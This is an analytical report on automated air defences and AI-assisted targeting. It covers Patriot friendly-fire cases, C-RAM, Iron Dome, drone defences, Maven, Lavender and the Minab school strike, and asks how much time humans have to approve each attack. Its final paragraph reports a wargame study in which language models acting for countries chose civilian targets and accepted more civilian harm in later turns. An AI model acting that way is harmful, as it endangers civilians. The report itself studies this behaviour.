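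| Automatic mode handled unusual or ambiguous tracks badly | Development studies before 1984, reports of close calls in 1991 and later operational tests, according to Hawley | A false track led to the launch that killed White |
| Crews might trust the automation too much | Hawley's 1992 paper | Crews accepted wrong labels in both cases |

The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that the trouble with Mode 4 had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Meanwhile, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, the Pentagon had invested $3 billion since 1991 in Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. Over the same period, Hawley writes, the Army cut Patriot operators' training and put less experienced crews at the consoles.

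Hawley gave the warnings, so he has an interest in this story. He quotes an investigator who told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The Army did not publish the paper at the time, and the version outsiders can read dates from 2005. But the British board and the Defense Science Board criticised much the same things, so the case does not depend on his word. Some causes seem to have been new, notably the transponder failure that gave the pilot no warning and the practice of keeping launchers on standby, which had begun only days before White died.

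### What monitoring does to people

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The average wait was much longer than a day. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the region for 30 days and engaged nine missiles, or one for every 200 days (4,800 hours) that a battery was on watch.

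*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reviews research on how long people can concentrate. Davies and Parasuraman (1982) found that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Keeping a log does not help much, because operators can write entries without thinking about them.

Other studies examine what happens when the operator has to step in. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1984) found that people who have handed a task to a machine are slower to notice that something is wrong and slower to take over again. Hawley and colleagues give no figure for this delay. Over time, people also lose the skill itself, as pilots do when they rely too heavily on the autopilot. Bainbridge (1987) worried that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the job by hand,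 and asked where their successors would learn those skills.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that more reliable automation does more harm when it fails. One remedy is to let operators move tasks back and forth between themselves and the computer. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) reported better performance from this than from a fixed division of work. Patriot's mode switch was a crude version of this, since it was close to all or nothing. Simulator training can also help maintain operators' skills, but it can't include exercises for faults that nobody has thought of.

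Most of this research comes from laboratories, cockpits and factories, and by 2003 some of it was 20 years old. It also fits the F/A-18 shooting better than the Tornado shooting. There is no sign that the crew that shot down the Tornado had stopped paying attention. They noticed the track, checked the transponder and applied the rules within a minute, but they trusted the system too much and had too little information. The F/A-18 shooting is a clearer case of late takeover. The tactical director had to step into an engagement that the computer was already running, and he either did not know or had forgotten what mode the batteries were in.

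### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, but Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trace the Army's heavier reliance on automatic operation to manuals and training. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics complained that its trainers taught "rote drills" more than judgment. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for checking transponders may well be malfunctioning and tells crews to send aircraft to look at the contact.

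A Patriot crew that had learned not to trust a missing reply as a sign of an enemy might have hesitated before firing at the Tornado. Under the same Navy manual, however, a crew must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A Navy crew with one minute and no aircraft to send could have followed that instruction and fired.

Part of the Army's preference for automation comes from its targets rather than its culture. A cruiser's officers often have minutes to judge an aircraft, while a Patriot crew facing a short-range ballistic missile may not. The Navy's approach has not prevented disasters either, as the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* show. Kahn and colleagues accept that neither approach is fail-safe, and four shootings over 36 years are far too few to show which is safer.

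Their comparison implies that if an operator approved the shot at the Tornado, switching Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic mode would not have saved it. Hawley goes further, saying that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He adds that the official requirement for "positive human control" over such weapons has often meant little more than having someone sit at the console.

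### What changed after 2003

The fastest and bluntest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery then had to get permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

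In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced changes to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, including satellite radios that gave battalion command posts a better link to higher headquarters. FlightGlobal reports a $51.4 million contract for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, to improve the radars and how they classify and identify tracks. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that the crew of every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of transponder failure.

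Training improved less. Hawley credits the Army with finally accepting that Patriot can be wrong. Instructors now cover incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the computer's labels. But courses had not become much longer by 2017, and soldiers still moved to other posts before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes.

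At least one later friendly-fire incident has occurred over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine compares it with the 2003 shootings but does not settle its cause, so it is too early to say whether any of the earlier faults contributed.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions. It also expected future wars to be harder, with batteries fighting aircraft and missiles at the same time. That would make control more difficult, because operators have less time for each target when there are more of them. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a battery facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs automatic mode, and that an operator who keeps interfering could let some of them through. He wants experts at the console who know when to trust the machine, but says the Army had not trained its crews to that standard.

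## Automatic defences against rockets and drones today

Hawley wanted to reserve Patriot's automatic mode for large salvos of ballistic missiles. Many armies now face salvos of much cheaper weapons, from insurgents' mortar shells to small drones. The table compares four defences against them. The 15-second figure comes from an Israeli account, and the other times are rough calculations for one typical threat.

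| Defence | Time available | What the machine decides | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based Phalanx (C-RAM) | About 25 s for a mortar shell fired from 3 km away | Whether the shell will land in the protected area, and where to aim | Confirms the target, or watches in automatic mode |
| Iron Dome | Under 15 s to decide at the shortest ranges; about 2 min for a rocket from 70 km | Where the rocket will land, and which interceptor suits it best | Approves the launch or only watches, depending on the account |
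| Trophy, on a tank | A third of a second for a rocket-propelled grenade from 100 m | Everything, once it is on | Switches it on or off |
| Counter-drone weapons | About 50 s for a drone at 40 m/s seen 2 km away | Tracks the drone and increasingly identifies it | Usually still approves the shot |

### A naval gun over a city

In 2005 the US Army began protecting its bases in Iraq with trailer-mounted Phalanx guns, some of them taken off warships. It called the system C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021), a discussion among retired officers who ran the programme, one recalls that the first equipment arrived about 11 months after the urgent request for it.

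The flight-time formula used for Iraq's missiles also gives rough flight times for shells and rockets. A mortar shell fired from 3 km away flies for about 25 seconds, and a rocket fired from 15 km away flies for about 55. But the small radar that detects mortar fire has a range of only about 7.5 km, so it would detect the rocket about 24 seconds before impact. The gun has a range of about 2 km, which the rocket crosses in under 6 seconds. This leaves less than 20 seconds between detection and the first possible shot, unless a longer-range radar has detected the launch.

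In the system described in the U.S. Army's short-range air defence manual, *FM 3-01.44* (2022), several radars send their tracks to a command computer, which compares them, predicts where the shell will land and sounds an alarm in the danger zone. The gun's own radar starts precise tracking only if the shell threatens the protected area. One of the retired officers remembers having to explain to commanders that a gun had let a projectile fly straight over it because the projectile was going to land somewhere else.

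C-RAM can run in manual or automatic mode. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, writes that a human operator certifies the target. False alarms were common at first, and the system normally waited for a second sensor to confirm an attack. According to Colonel David Shank, a former operations officer with the guns in Iraq, crews learned where the enemy usually fired from and could then engage manually without waiting for the second sensor. Human control therefore sometimes made the system faster, but it replaced an independent check with the crew's expectations, which is risky, as the *Vincennes* showed.

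Misidentification is a smaller risk with a mortar shell than with an aircraft. Nothing friendly normally follows that arc towards a base, so the operator does not have to work out who is aboard or what they intend. The harder problem is avoiding harm to others in the line of fire. A ship's missed rounds usually fall into the sea, but a gun in Baghdad fires over streets and into airspace that helicopters use.

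The Army therefore replaced the solid naval rounds with explosive ones that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. According to Kenney, this reduces injuries on the ground but cannot rule them out, because fragments still fall. Crews also map "no fire" zones when they set up a gun, but each zone leaves a gap in the defence, as one covering the *Missouri* would have for the *Jarrett*. A separate radar, the Sentinel, can query an aircraft's transponder.

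C-RAM put a naval gun to a very different use, but the Army changed the ammunition, radars and procedures to suit the new surroundings. It had done less to adapt Patriot by 2003.

### Who fires Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome since 2011. A battery has three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptor missiles each and can defend up to 150 square kilometres, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system does not fire at those heading for open ground. This saves interceptors, but if the map of populated areas is out of date, the system could leave people undefended without anyone choosing to.

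Sources disagree about who decides to fire. According to Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018), the computer decides alone because the shortest-range rockets and mortar shells from Gaza leave less than 15 seconds. The five soldiers monitoring the battery from a trailer have no time to press a button. But an operator told Israel Today that soldiers "must decide in a flash" which rockets to stop, and the magazine adds that a soldier always presses the firing switch. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* also describes a role for the operator, to whom the computer suggests the best interception after comparing more than 800 possibilities for each target and taking account of no-fire zones and friendly aircraft.

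These accounts may describe different ranges or settings. A rocket fired from 70 km away flies for about two minutes, long enough for a soldier to approve an interceptor launch, but a mortar shell fired from just across the border leaves little time to respond.

Soldiers can also give less attention to approving each launch when many rockets arrive together. The Israeli missile-defence expert Uzi Rubin says in Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome* that a launcher can fire all 20 interceptors in about ten seconds. Four launchers could fire 80 in the same time. If a soldier needed three seconds to approve each one, the approvals would take four minutes, so to keep up that rate of fire the soldier would have to approve launches in groups or leave the system on.

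### Trophy and the case for a five-second delay

Trophy, an Israeli system, protects tanks from anti-tank rockets and missiles. Radars around the vehicle detect an incoming rocket, a computer works out whether it will hit, and a launcher destroys it with a burst of metal fragments. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres per second covers 100 metres in a third of a second. That is barely longer than a person takes to react to an expected signal, and the crew does not expect the grenade. A guided missile fired from 3 km away may take ten seconds or more to arrive, but the crew may not see it.

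The crew's only real decision is whether to have Trophy on, and that decision affects people outside the tank because fragments from an interception can injure soldiers walking beside it or bystanders in a narrow street. Tanks often fight in towns with infantry close by, so anyone approving such a system should expect this risk.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It would exempt Trophy, the similar Iron Fist and C-RAM, arguing that physics sets the time available to them. That is plainly true of Trophy against a grenade, but less clearly true of C-RAM, because a shell that the radar detects early leaves more than five seconds to respond.

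The five-second figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers understood almost nothing of the situation, and after about seven seconds they understood little more. But a driver can look at the road, while a radar operator may have to find out whether an aircraft's transponder is broken. The group also writes that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, whereas the British board of inquiry put the time at about one minute. If a minute was not enough, a guaranteed five seconds would probably not have helped.

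### Drones: more targets, not faster ones

A single small drone is a fairly slow target. If it flies at 40 metres per second and is detected 2 km away, it arrives in 50 seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to judge it leaves 20 seconds for the weapon to work. If thirty drones arrive together, the same operator has time to judge only one, so the defence would need thirty operators to judge them all.

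Saturation now pushes armies towards automatic fire more than speed does. Anti-ship missiles in 1980 were already much faster than most of today's drones, but now even a small state or a non-state group can afford to launch many weapons at once.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of US Army Space and Missile Defense Command, argued in August 2025 that swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences, according to Defense One. He wanted a system that could identify the threat and "auto-select the right interceptor", and said of such autonomy: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." He also thought that adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than relying on automatic weapons alone. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 reflects a similar view.

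Some of the work can be automated while an operator still decides whether to fire. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, a 2026 interview sponsored by the defence company L3Harris, an industry representative named Shand describes operators as the scarcest resource in counter-drone defence. Radar, cameras and radio receivers may each raise an alarm about the same drone, and sorting out ten alerts for one object takes time. L3Harris has a commercial interest, but the point is sound. Automatically merging the ten alerts into one saves operators time and, unlike automatic firing, leaves the decision to fire to them.

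### Where machine learning comes in

Phalanx's rules about speed and heading work badly for small drones, because birds can be about the same size and just as slow. Engineers therefore use machine-learning systems trained on camera images, radar echoes or radio signals. Gainey expects AI to help define a threat and distinguish it from other objects.

Recognising a drone's model does not show which side is flying it. Both armies in Ukraine fly some of the same commercial models, and small drones often carry no transponder to identify them. A program could therefore recognise every model correctly and still shoot down its own side's drones.

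There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten interceptors to ten drones, one each, far too many for a person to compare. A computer can find a good match with ordinary calculation, without machine learning, as computers on warships began to do against aircraft in the 1960s. Iron Dome's 800 comparisons may not need machine learning either. Learning could help predict which weapon is likely to work against which drone, but it matters most in identification, the step that went wrong with the *Vincennes* and with Patriot.

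The US Marine Corps' new MADIS combines radar, cameras and a jammer, and can carry Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun. In March 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anduril $200 million to make it more autonomous. American forces are also testing Edda, a portable gun turret that its suppliers describe as autonomous and AI-driven. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* reports their claim that it can engage a drone for as little as $7. The unspecified "large number" of tests does not show how often the turret mistakes something else for a drone.

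On land, these weapons operate above people. A drone that has been shot down or jammed may still be carrying its explosive when it falls. At a civilian airport, the sensors also have to distinguish threats from helicopters, light aircraft and civilian camera drones.

### Russia's claim for the S-350

The Russian news agency RIA Novosti, quoting unnamed sources, claimed that an S-350 missile system had shot down a Ukrainian aircraft in fully automatic mode, the first time an S-350 had done so in combat. Armada International's *How long can NATO abstain from using killer robots?* reports that Denis Manturov, a Russian deputy prime minister, later confirmed this. His confirmation adds little because he belongs to the government making the claim. The claim as reported includes no technical detail or independent evidence.

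The claim is technically plausible, since Phalanx and Patriot could fire by themselves decades earlier. Russia's larger S-400 reportedly responds in 9 to 10 seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. The claim, if true, would therefore not show that Russia had crossed a new technical threshold. It also leaves out what people did beforehand, such as closing the airspace or limiting the area in which the system could fire.

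The more troubling part would be the choice of target. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes four minutes to cover the 60 km to the launcher. It could release a weapon before then, and the interceptor needs time to fly, but a crew would probably still have had time to assess it. Armada International uses the incident to argue that faster missiles and larger numbers of targets make a ban on autonomous weapons unlikely, but a single aircraft is a weak example of either.

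### Harpy and the V2U

Attack drones choose their own targets for a different reason, which is that their operators may not know where the targets are at launch. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can circle for hours and dive on an enemy radar when it finds one. It is a rule-based system that compares the radar's transmissions with a list of stored signals. This comparison doesn't show who is near the radar, so the operators have to consider that before launch.

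Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly finds its targets with onboard sensors and AI. Just Security bases this on information from Ukrainian intelligence, which has good access to wreckage but serves one side in the war. A drone with a trained camera program might find a tank that Harpy can miss because the tank is not transmitting. The program might also select a tractor, which Harpy's list rules out.

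The V2U works without an operator because jamming can cut the radio link, and Harpy does so because the radars it hunts may switch on at any time. Neither drone has to fire within seconds, so the lack of time that justifies automatic fire for Phalanx or Trophy does not justify it for the V2U or Harpy.

It is hard to prove that a drone selected a target by itself in combat. UN experts reported in 2021 that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operators, but its manufacturer disputes that it was fully autonomous. A test in Sweden in January 2026 provides better evidence. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by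 with a working connection. The test used a few chosen objects on a snowy range, where selecting a target is much easier than on a road full of refugees and army lorries.

### Have air defences set a precedent?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automatic air defence have lowered the standard for human control. As machines took over more tasks, operators went from running engagements to supervising them, and armed forces came to regard this as normal. They fear that this unspoken norm will undercut any treaty that requires meaningful human control.

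Bode and Watts draw their evidence from four friendly-fire and airliner cases and a catalogue that they describe as covering 28 systems. The catalogue's first version has 27 entries and omits Iron Dome, which their report counts. They use response time and the number of targets a system can handle at once as rough measures of automation. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the French Crotale, respond in about six seconds, and Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate in that time.

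But response time measures how fast the machine can act, not how long the operator has to decide. If a missile is 50 seconds away, a system that needs six seconds could leave the operator up to 44 seconds. The catalogue also relies heavily on manufacturers' advertising and press reports, and Watts and Bode often could not establish which mode crews use in combat. They acknowledge these limits.

Not all the upgrades in the report reduce the human role. Crotale gained a thermal camera that lets the operator see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, and Goalkeeper's new console reportedly lets the operator track fast boats by hand. The report also cites Goalkeeper's "new algorithms" as evidence of AI, although an algorithm can be an ordinary set of written rules. Patriot fits the report's argument better, at least until 2003, because the Army came to rely on an automatic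 mode that it had first told crews not to use.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose call for a treaty Bode and Watts support, offers one reply. It wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay under meaningful human control because they "operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments", attack munitions instead of people, and let a human override them. The British government had similarly told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx.

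Supervision is the weakest of these arguments for automatic defences. A crew can override Trophy only by switching it off beforehand, and "authorise" may mean approving one shot or turning on automatic mode for the night. The claim that these systems are local is true of C-RAM, which protects one base with a short-range gun, but much less true of Patriot or the S-400.

Automatic defences attack only objects when they fire at mortar shells and rockets, but the catalogue includes systems that can shoot down aircraft with people inside. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and an Iranian Tor shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020. Both shootdowns happened over land, in airspace that civilians used. They do not show that automatic fire was to blame. According to Iran's own investigators, the operator in Tehran misidentified the airliner and fired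 without permission.

There is good evidence that these systems save lives, though not as good as their supporters suggest. Riki Ellison, founder of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, credits C-RAM with saving "thousands and thousands" of lives in Afghanistan, but gives no count of what the shells would have hit. An account from Basra is more convincing. Militants there had fired long-range rockets every Thursday for five weeks and killed American soldiers. The guns made a successful interception within 48 hours of being sent there. Some of the credit also belongs to the alarms, which save lives even when nothing is intercepted. Bases without guns used the same radars to warn people to take cover.

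Bode and Watts are right that a human veto can be meaningless and that people use old systems to justify new ones, but their evidence does not show that human control has become a formality across all 28 systems. Diplomats weakened a text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, when the United States and Russia pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgment and control. TechRadar quotes Stop Killer Robots as saying that the non-binding result had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", but its report does not show that habits from air defence caused this.

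The precedent applies most safely to a defence like C-RAM, where the target's path shows that it is a threat and the gun covers a small area that its crew knows well. With MADIS, the target's path does not show this, because a drone can turn, wait or fly home. MADIS can also carry Stingers, which can bring down helicopters. Before such a system fires by itself, its commander needs good evidence that it can recognise a drone and that nothing else in that airspace looks like one.

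## AI-assisted targeting and the time left for human approval

Air-defence crews have to act quickly because an aircraft or missile is approaching, and a faster missile leaves them less time. Staff planning to bomb a headquarters or a bridge usually have no such deadline, because the target stays where it is. Some targets do move, such as a lorry carrying a missile launcher, but planning air attacks took a long time mainly because people had to collect reports, compare photographs and match weapons to targets. Software now does much of this in minutes, so staff can prepare more attacks in a day, but somebody still has to approve each one.

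### From sensor data to a proposed target

The best-known software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes. US forces used it heavily in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven is a decision-support system, which gives people information and recommendations but does not fire anything. It works roughly like this:

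1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. Image-recognition programs pick out objects that may be military.
3. The software ranks the possible targets.
4. For each target, it finds the friendly unit best placed to attack and drafts options, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
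5. A commander decides what to attack and when.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described the combined picture and the drafting of options in March 2026. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that planners click, drag and drop in a single program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says that people keep the final decision. People also do less visible work beforehand, such as maintaining the databases that record what each building is and reviewing the risk to civilians.

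*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the Iran war, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The paper also states that Maven cut the time needed by a factor of 100, but the figures it gives are staff numbers.

Accounts differ on what Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, contributes to targeting. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both may describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target once a planner accepts it. But the figure for suggestions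 may be wrong, because about 1,000 targets were hit that day, and planners are unlikely to have accepted every suggestion and added none of their own.

### How many minutes each target gets

If *k* approval teams work around the clock and share *N* proposed targets a day, each target gets

$t = 1440\,k/N$

minutes, because a day has 1,440 minutes. Ten teams sharing 1,000 proposals have 14.4 minutes for each. The table varies the numbers. The teams are invented, but the first row uses the average pace of the Iran war's first month, in which the attackers struck 13,000 targets according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

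| Proposed targets a day | Approval teams | Minutes for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 10 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 10, each working 12 hours | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 2.9 |

These figures overstate the time available for each review, because teams also review proposals they reject. If they reject half, 1,000 attacks a day require 2,000 reviews, and the time for each falls from 14.4 minutes to 7.2.

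Approval becomes a formality when reviewers have less time than they need to find a reason to refuse. Suppose that reading the file takes 5 minutes, comparing old and recent satellite images takes 10, and searching maps and public records for a school or clinic takes 15. A team with 33 minutes can do all of this. With 14.4 minutes, it has to skip the public records and hurry over the images. With 4.3 minutes, it cannot finish reading the file, so its approval adds little to the software's proposal. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) likewise argue in *Beyond Killer Robots* that being formally in the loop is not enough.

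An average can be misleading, because teams need not spend the same time on every target. If 900 of the 1,000 are familiar military sites that take five minutes each, the ten teams have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This is a sensible way to work, but it depends on the teams recognising which cases are difficult. A school that the database lists as a naval facility would get only five minutes of review.

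### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call alleged, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to their report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man, and knew that about one in ten of the markings was wrong. At that rate, a single officer could approve attacks on everyone on the list in about 206 hours, including some 3,700 people marked by mistake.

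The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal requirements.

Kahn and her co-authors think the claim that decisions took only seconds was probably wrong. Relying on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, commanders made the most important human judgment before any name reached a reviewer. A commander who accepts weaker evidence gets a longer list with a larger share of mistakes. Even an officer who spends an hour on each name may approve many of those mistakes, because they meet the commander's standard.

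The two explanations can both be true, since a low standard also produces more names to review. Israel's use of Lavender and a second system, Gospel, to support targeting in Gaza is much better established than the time officers spent reviewing each name. The evidence on review times is mostly anonymous testimony on one side and an official denial on the other.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

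The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in a separate system in 2019, but the main targeting database continued to list it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

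Targeting officials reportedly relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field, so either the pictures were older than reported or nobody recognised what was in them.

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that this demand left less time to settle the target list. The units responsible for protecting civilians had lost staff and never reviewed the site.

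Sources agree less about AI's role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the officials blamed over-reliance on AI tools and said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blame the mistake on people, not AI.

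It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target or planners took it from an existing list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site, but no official has confirmed this. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but he did not take part in the inquiry.

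The Pentagon's own report might settle some of this, but in October 2026 its officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

Reviewers would probably not have saved the school by spending a few more minutes on the same file. They needed a recent image, the analyst's note or a public map, which someone could have looked for in any of the years before the war. The hurry in February mattered because it removed one of the last chances to find them. More automation might have helped. NDTV reports that several targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. After the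 attack, Palantir built new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, which suggests that such a check was feasible.

The disagreement over what Maven was supposed to do is also about approved and foreseeable use. Palantir says it was never responsible for finding errors in the intelligence. But Maven combines more than 150 inputs, which gives users some reason to think it compares them, and anyone approving the system could have expected hurried staff to rely on it to do so. There is a separate dispute over whether decision-support software needs a legal review at all.

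### The unpublished doctrine of April 2026

Two months after the Minab attack, the Pentagon approved its revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure US forces use to choose what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders know the revision mainly through Bloomberg's report.

The new chapter on the future, which envisages the shift from human approval to human monitoring, also states that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. It holds commanders responsible whichever tool they use. The document calls for, but does not supply, clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI.

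A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. But the reply leaves open which decisions count as critical, and a commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets with one signature is arguably in the loop for all of them.

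Moving from approval to monitoring would also mean that when reviewers fall behind, the system attacks targets nobody has had time to examine, as an automatic gun does, instead of leaving them alone. This may have been intended only for targets that would otherwise escape, but the passages of the doctrine that Bloomberg quotes contain no such limit.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a wrong recommendation because of automation bias. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university.

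Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice. The experimenters said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

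The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could see the right answer:

| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change when the AI's advice was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first of these percentages understates the danger because it includes rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that 18.2 per cent of the public and 8.3 per cent of the cadets would follow it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source was well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the description made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

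The last row of the table seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because the number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. This makes it doubtful that the row shows "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine, as Kahn and her co-authors interpret it. They acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

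The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but military training may not have caused it. The cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public did. They were also students earning a little course credit, with no experience of approving targets for days on end. Officers in a war might do better or much worse.

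The experiment measured only one form of automation bias, in which people follow bad advice. In the other form, people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the second form is closer to what happened there, since staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and were reassured when it flagged nothing. Participants who looked at a picture for ten seconds had no chance to make that mistake. The cadets' relative caution would not have helped much either, because the error was in a record that looked official.

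### Escalation at machine speed

So far, a person has approved each attack, and the risk has been that the approval means little. Some analysts also worry about what would happen if both sides in a crisis let machines respond to each other. If each force needed ten seconds to detect an attack and strike back at its source, the two could launch twelve attacks between them in two minutes, the time American officers needed to convene a conference during the false alarm of 6 June 1980. Leaders would then begin their discussion with a small war already under way.

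Such a spiral requires machines that are allowed to attack the other side. Two ships with Phalanx on automatic do not normally start one, because shooting down a missile gives the other ship's gun nothing to shoot at. Nor does Maven, as long as people approve its proposals. Systems that both choose and launch counter-attacks could start one, and the new US doctrine seems to allow for such systems in the future.

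The evidence from wargames is limited. In 2020, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players were moving imaginary forces, and one game can show how such escalation might begin but not how likely it is.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) act for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets in some of the simulations. The average civilian harm they accepted, measured by a score for simulated casualties, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models differed widely, with Llama choosing 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90.

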